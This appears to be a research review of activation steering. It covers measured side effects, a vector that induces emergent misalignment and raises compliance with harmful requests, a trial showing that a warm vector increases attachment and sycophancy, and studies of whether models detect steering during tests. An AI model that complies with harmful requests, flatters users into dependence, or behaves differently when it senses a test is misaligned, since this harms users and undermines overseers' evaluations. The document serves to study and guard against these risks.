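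*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* has the widest survey of side effects. The researchers steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. A judge model scored the replies for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers measured how each score changed as steering strength rose. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 per vector. The typical effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, and many reflected one trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. The exact counts depend on the judge. A second model agreed closely with the judge, but human raters reproduced its ordering for only 4 of 15 main behaviours.

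A common safety check compares a new vector with the model's refusal vector and treats a low cosine similarity as reassuring. The check failed in this survey, where similarity to the refusal vector had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. The similarity between two vectors is also the same whichever one we add, so it can't capture effects that depend on which one is added. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

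The researchers suggest forecasting side effects from unsteered text instead:

predicted effect = (W v) · r

Here v is the steering vector, and r is a probe for the other behaviour, placed a few layers later. The matrix W estimates how the layers in between transform a change made at the steering layer. The formula got the direction right for 68 to 78% of the side effects in the tenth it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. That is accurate enough to help decide which side effects to test first, but not to replace the tests.

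Siu and colleagues reduced side effects by discarding settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering often worked better, but side effects often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble its intended targets. This reduced side effects in most cases but worked poorly for bias, because prompts about bias looked so much like ordinary ones that the method applied the vector too often. Even with conditional steering, one vector meant to reduce hallucination made Llama more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

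In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) choose the shift that disturbs other directions as little as possible. In Qwen2.5 14B, the more a vector disturbed those directions, the lower the model's accuracy on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Their measure of disturbance could therefore give early warning of lost accuracy, but these results don't show that it would also warn of flattery or political drift.

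### Emergent misalignment from a narrow vector

A vector can also carry bad behaviour from one subject into many others. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can do this too, as the experiment with false answers showed, and researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a vector could cause it in a model whose weights had not changed. (They are a different group from the Cao and colleagues who developed BiPO.)

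One study fine-tuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and computed a vector from the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. It then added an amplified version of the vector to the original model and gave the steered model harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The requests covered 16 categories, including disinformation and economic harm. The table gives the percentage of replies that were both harmful and coherent.

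| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
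| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

In Qwen3.5 27B, vectors made from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate of harmful replies on both benchmarks. With a vector made in the same way from secure code, the model gave no harmful replies, and 612 of its 613 replies were coherent. The harm therefore depended on the code being insecure and didn't come simply from disturbing the model or training it on code.

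The control model, fine-tuned on secure code, gave harmful replies to 9.9% of the requests on one benchmark and 15.0% on the other, although steering with its vector caused none. A vector can fail to reproduce some of the harm that fine-tuning causes, so finding no harm from one doesn't show that the other is safe.

The study is good evidence that a vector from one narrow task can weaken refusals on many subjects. It is weaker evidence of emergent misalignment in the original sense, which includes volunteering hostile or dangerous views in answer to innocent questions. These benchmarks consist of direct requests for harm, which a model can refuse even if it volunteers such views elsewhere.

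Cao, Lou and colleagues also conclude that steering is generally worse than fine-tuning. The steered models had higher rates throughout the table, but they received an amplified version of the change that fine-tuning made. For Qwen3.5 27B, the gap on StrongREJECT was only 3.5 points, and another experiment with apparently identical settings gave 33.6% instead of 23.3%. The ranking is more convincing for Qwen2.5 Coder and Llama, where the gaps are much larger.

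A team may take a vector from a fine-tuned model without knowing what else the training changed. To check, the team can give the model harmful requests on unrelated subjects with the vector switched on. If the model complies more often than it does without the vector, a second vector built from harmless examples of the same task will help show whether the training data caused the increase.

### Effects on people who talk to a steered model

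The human trial used the relationship-seeking vector, trained with BiPO, to vary how warm and personal the assistant was. Adding the vector made the model express more personality and emotion, talk about itself and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. They talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people on each. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional subjects or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and a follow-up about a month later.

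The next table compares people who had a positive dose with people who had a negative one. All outcomes use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
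| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |

The warmer models' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week grew over the month, and grew faster with warmer models, even as people felt less understood. The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. They found the pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that it affects one additional person for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one.

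A month with a warm model produced no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm model, but this effect shrank over the month.

More warmth did not always mean a stronger effect. The researchers fitted curves of the form

outcome = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

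where λ is the dose. For engagement and attachment, b₁ was positive and the other two slopes were negative, so the curve rises with moderate warmth and then turns down. Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and wanting future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5. With only five doses, the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of 0.28. Ordinary assistants may therefore already be fairly close to the most engaging level.

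The trial is strong evidence that the vector changed how people felt about the model, because doses were assigned at random. It is less clear that warmth was the cause, since the vector also made the model more sycophantic and people may have responded partly to being agreed with. The table compares warm models with cold ones, so it doesn't show the effect of adding warmth to an ordinary assistant.

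The evidence for dependence is weaker still, and the trial's results are better read as early signs than as a diagnosis. The trial based each person's trend in "wanting" on one question about sadness, asked weekly for four weeks, and some people would fit the pattern by chance. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the studies do not show true attachment or behavioural addiction.

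Users may also be unable to turn the behaviour off by asking. At steering strengths of 1.5 and −1.5, simulated requests such as "act more like a tool" changed the model's style by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for models that got their style from a prompt. This stability suited the experiment because participants couldn't undo the steering they were assigned. In a product, users would lose that choice, so a steered companion needs a separate control for reducing the strength.

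A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would have seen the warm models when users found them most appealing. Finding the later effects requires following users over weeks of repeated use and measuring their wellbeing and reliance as well as their enjoyment.

### Why good test results can mislead

A safety test of a model without steering doesn't measure how the model will behave once an operator adds a vector. In the study of insecure code, the original models refused nearly every harmful request, but steering made them comply without changing their weights. Testing the vector on one task is not enough either, because its effects often transfer poorly to other tasks.

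A low rate of harmful replies can also mean that the model has stopped making sense, as models tend to at high steering strengths. When Cao, Lou and colleagues increased the strength in one series of tests on Qwen3.5 27B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 37.4% and then fell to zero. At that point, only 4 of the 313 replies were coherent. Reporting harm and coherence separately shows when this has happened.

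Steering can also appear to repair a model fully on one benchmark when the repair is only partial. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned replies from 0 to 40.7%. Adding an honesty vector from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's score on an honesty benchmark above the original's, but it recovered only part of what it had lost on the broader test of alignment.

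In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) also tried to repair a model after harmful fine-tuning, but neither steering nor further fine-tuning on harmless responses removed the harmful behaviour. The misalignment score was 50.4 with the best steering result and 40.8 after the further fine-tuning.

Researchers also use steering in safety tests, usually assuming that the model can't detect it. If it can, it may behave differently while steered, and the test would then be a poor measure of its normal behaviour. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) tested whether seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters could detect steering. Without special training, the models reported an added vector in 0 to 8% of trials. After fine-tuning for the task, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not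 seen in training and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. It never reported a vector when none had been added.

In Gemma 2 9B, the detector caught about 90% of CAA vectors but only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis, which pointed in quite different directions. Learning to detect vectors also didn't help the models resist them. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered towards particular wrong answers, all five models tested gave those answers more often after the detection training. In Gemma, the share rose from 14% to 40%. This was partly because the original models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

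A model that correctly reports being steered may not have noticed a change in its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) revisits an experiment in which Anthropic told its Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked what they detected. Claude sometimes reported the injection correctly. But the experiment compared steered trials only with normal ones, so a model could succeed just by noticing that something was unusual.

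Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B seemed to detect steering in the original version of the test. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Both models often described the odd prompt as an injected thought. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

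These models did better at the original task than the untrained models in *Steering Awareness*, perhaps because Singh and colleagues searched for the layer and strength at which steering was easiest to detect. Their results don't rule out introspection, and Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach a model to tell the two cases apart. For now, a model's statement that it is or isn't being steered is poor evidence. The operator's records of which vectors were active are a much better source.

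### Who can steer a model

Anyone who can edit a model's activations can also weaken its safeguards.

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model and has the hardware to run it can steer it, including companies that host the model for others. The developer can approve its own steered version but can't control what other people do with their copies. With a closed model, only staff whose work gives them access to the model's internals can steer it, so the developer can restrict who may add or change a vector and keep a record of each change.

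Ordinary users of a hosted model can't apply steering vectors, because they can only send and receive text and have no access to the hidden states. Outside researchers face the same limit. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Anthropic's experiment on the original model, which isn't available outside the company, and the human trial used Llama because training the vector required open weights.

Users can't see whether the operator is steering the model they are talking to, because a steering vector adds no instruction to the conversation. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore recommend that operators disclose when they are steering a model's emotions or personality, and get consent if the purpose is to persuade.

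### A checklist before approval

Someone asked to approve a steered system can work through these points:

1. Ask why a prompt isn't enough, and compare the two on the same tests.
2. Find out which data and which model the vector came from. If it came from a fine-tuned model, run a control vector built from harmless examples.
3. Test the whole system as users will meet it, with the same vector, layer, strength and system prompt.
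4. Include harmful requests on unrelated subjects, false claims by users, flattery, bias and privacy, as well as knowledge and reasoning.
5. Report harmful replies and incoherent replies separately, at every strength the system allows, and set a maximum.
6. If people will use the system for company or emotional support, follow a group of them for several weeks and measure wellbeing and reliance.
7. Tell users about the steering, and give them a way to reduce it or turn it off.
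8. Limit who can change the vector, and log the vector and its settings for every conversation.
9. Repeat the safety tests after any change to the model, the vector or its settings.
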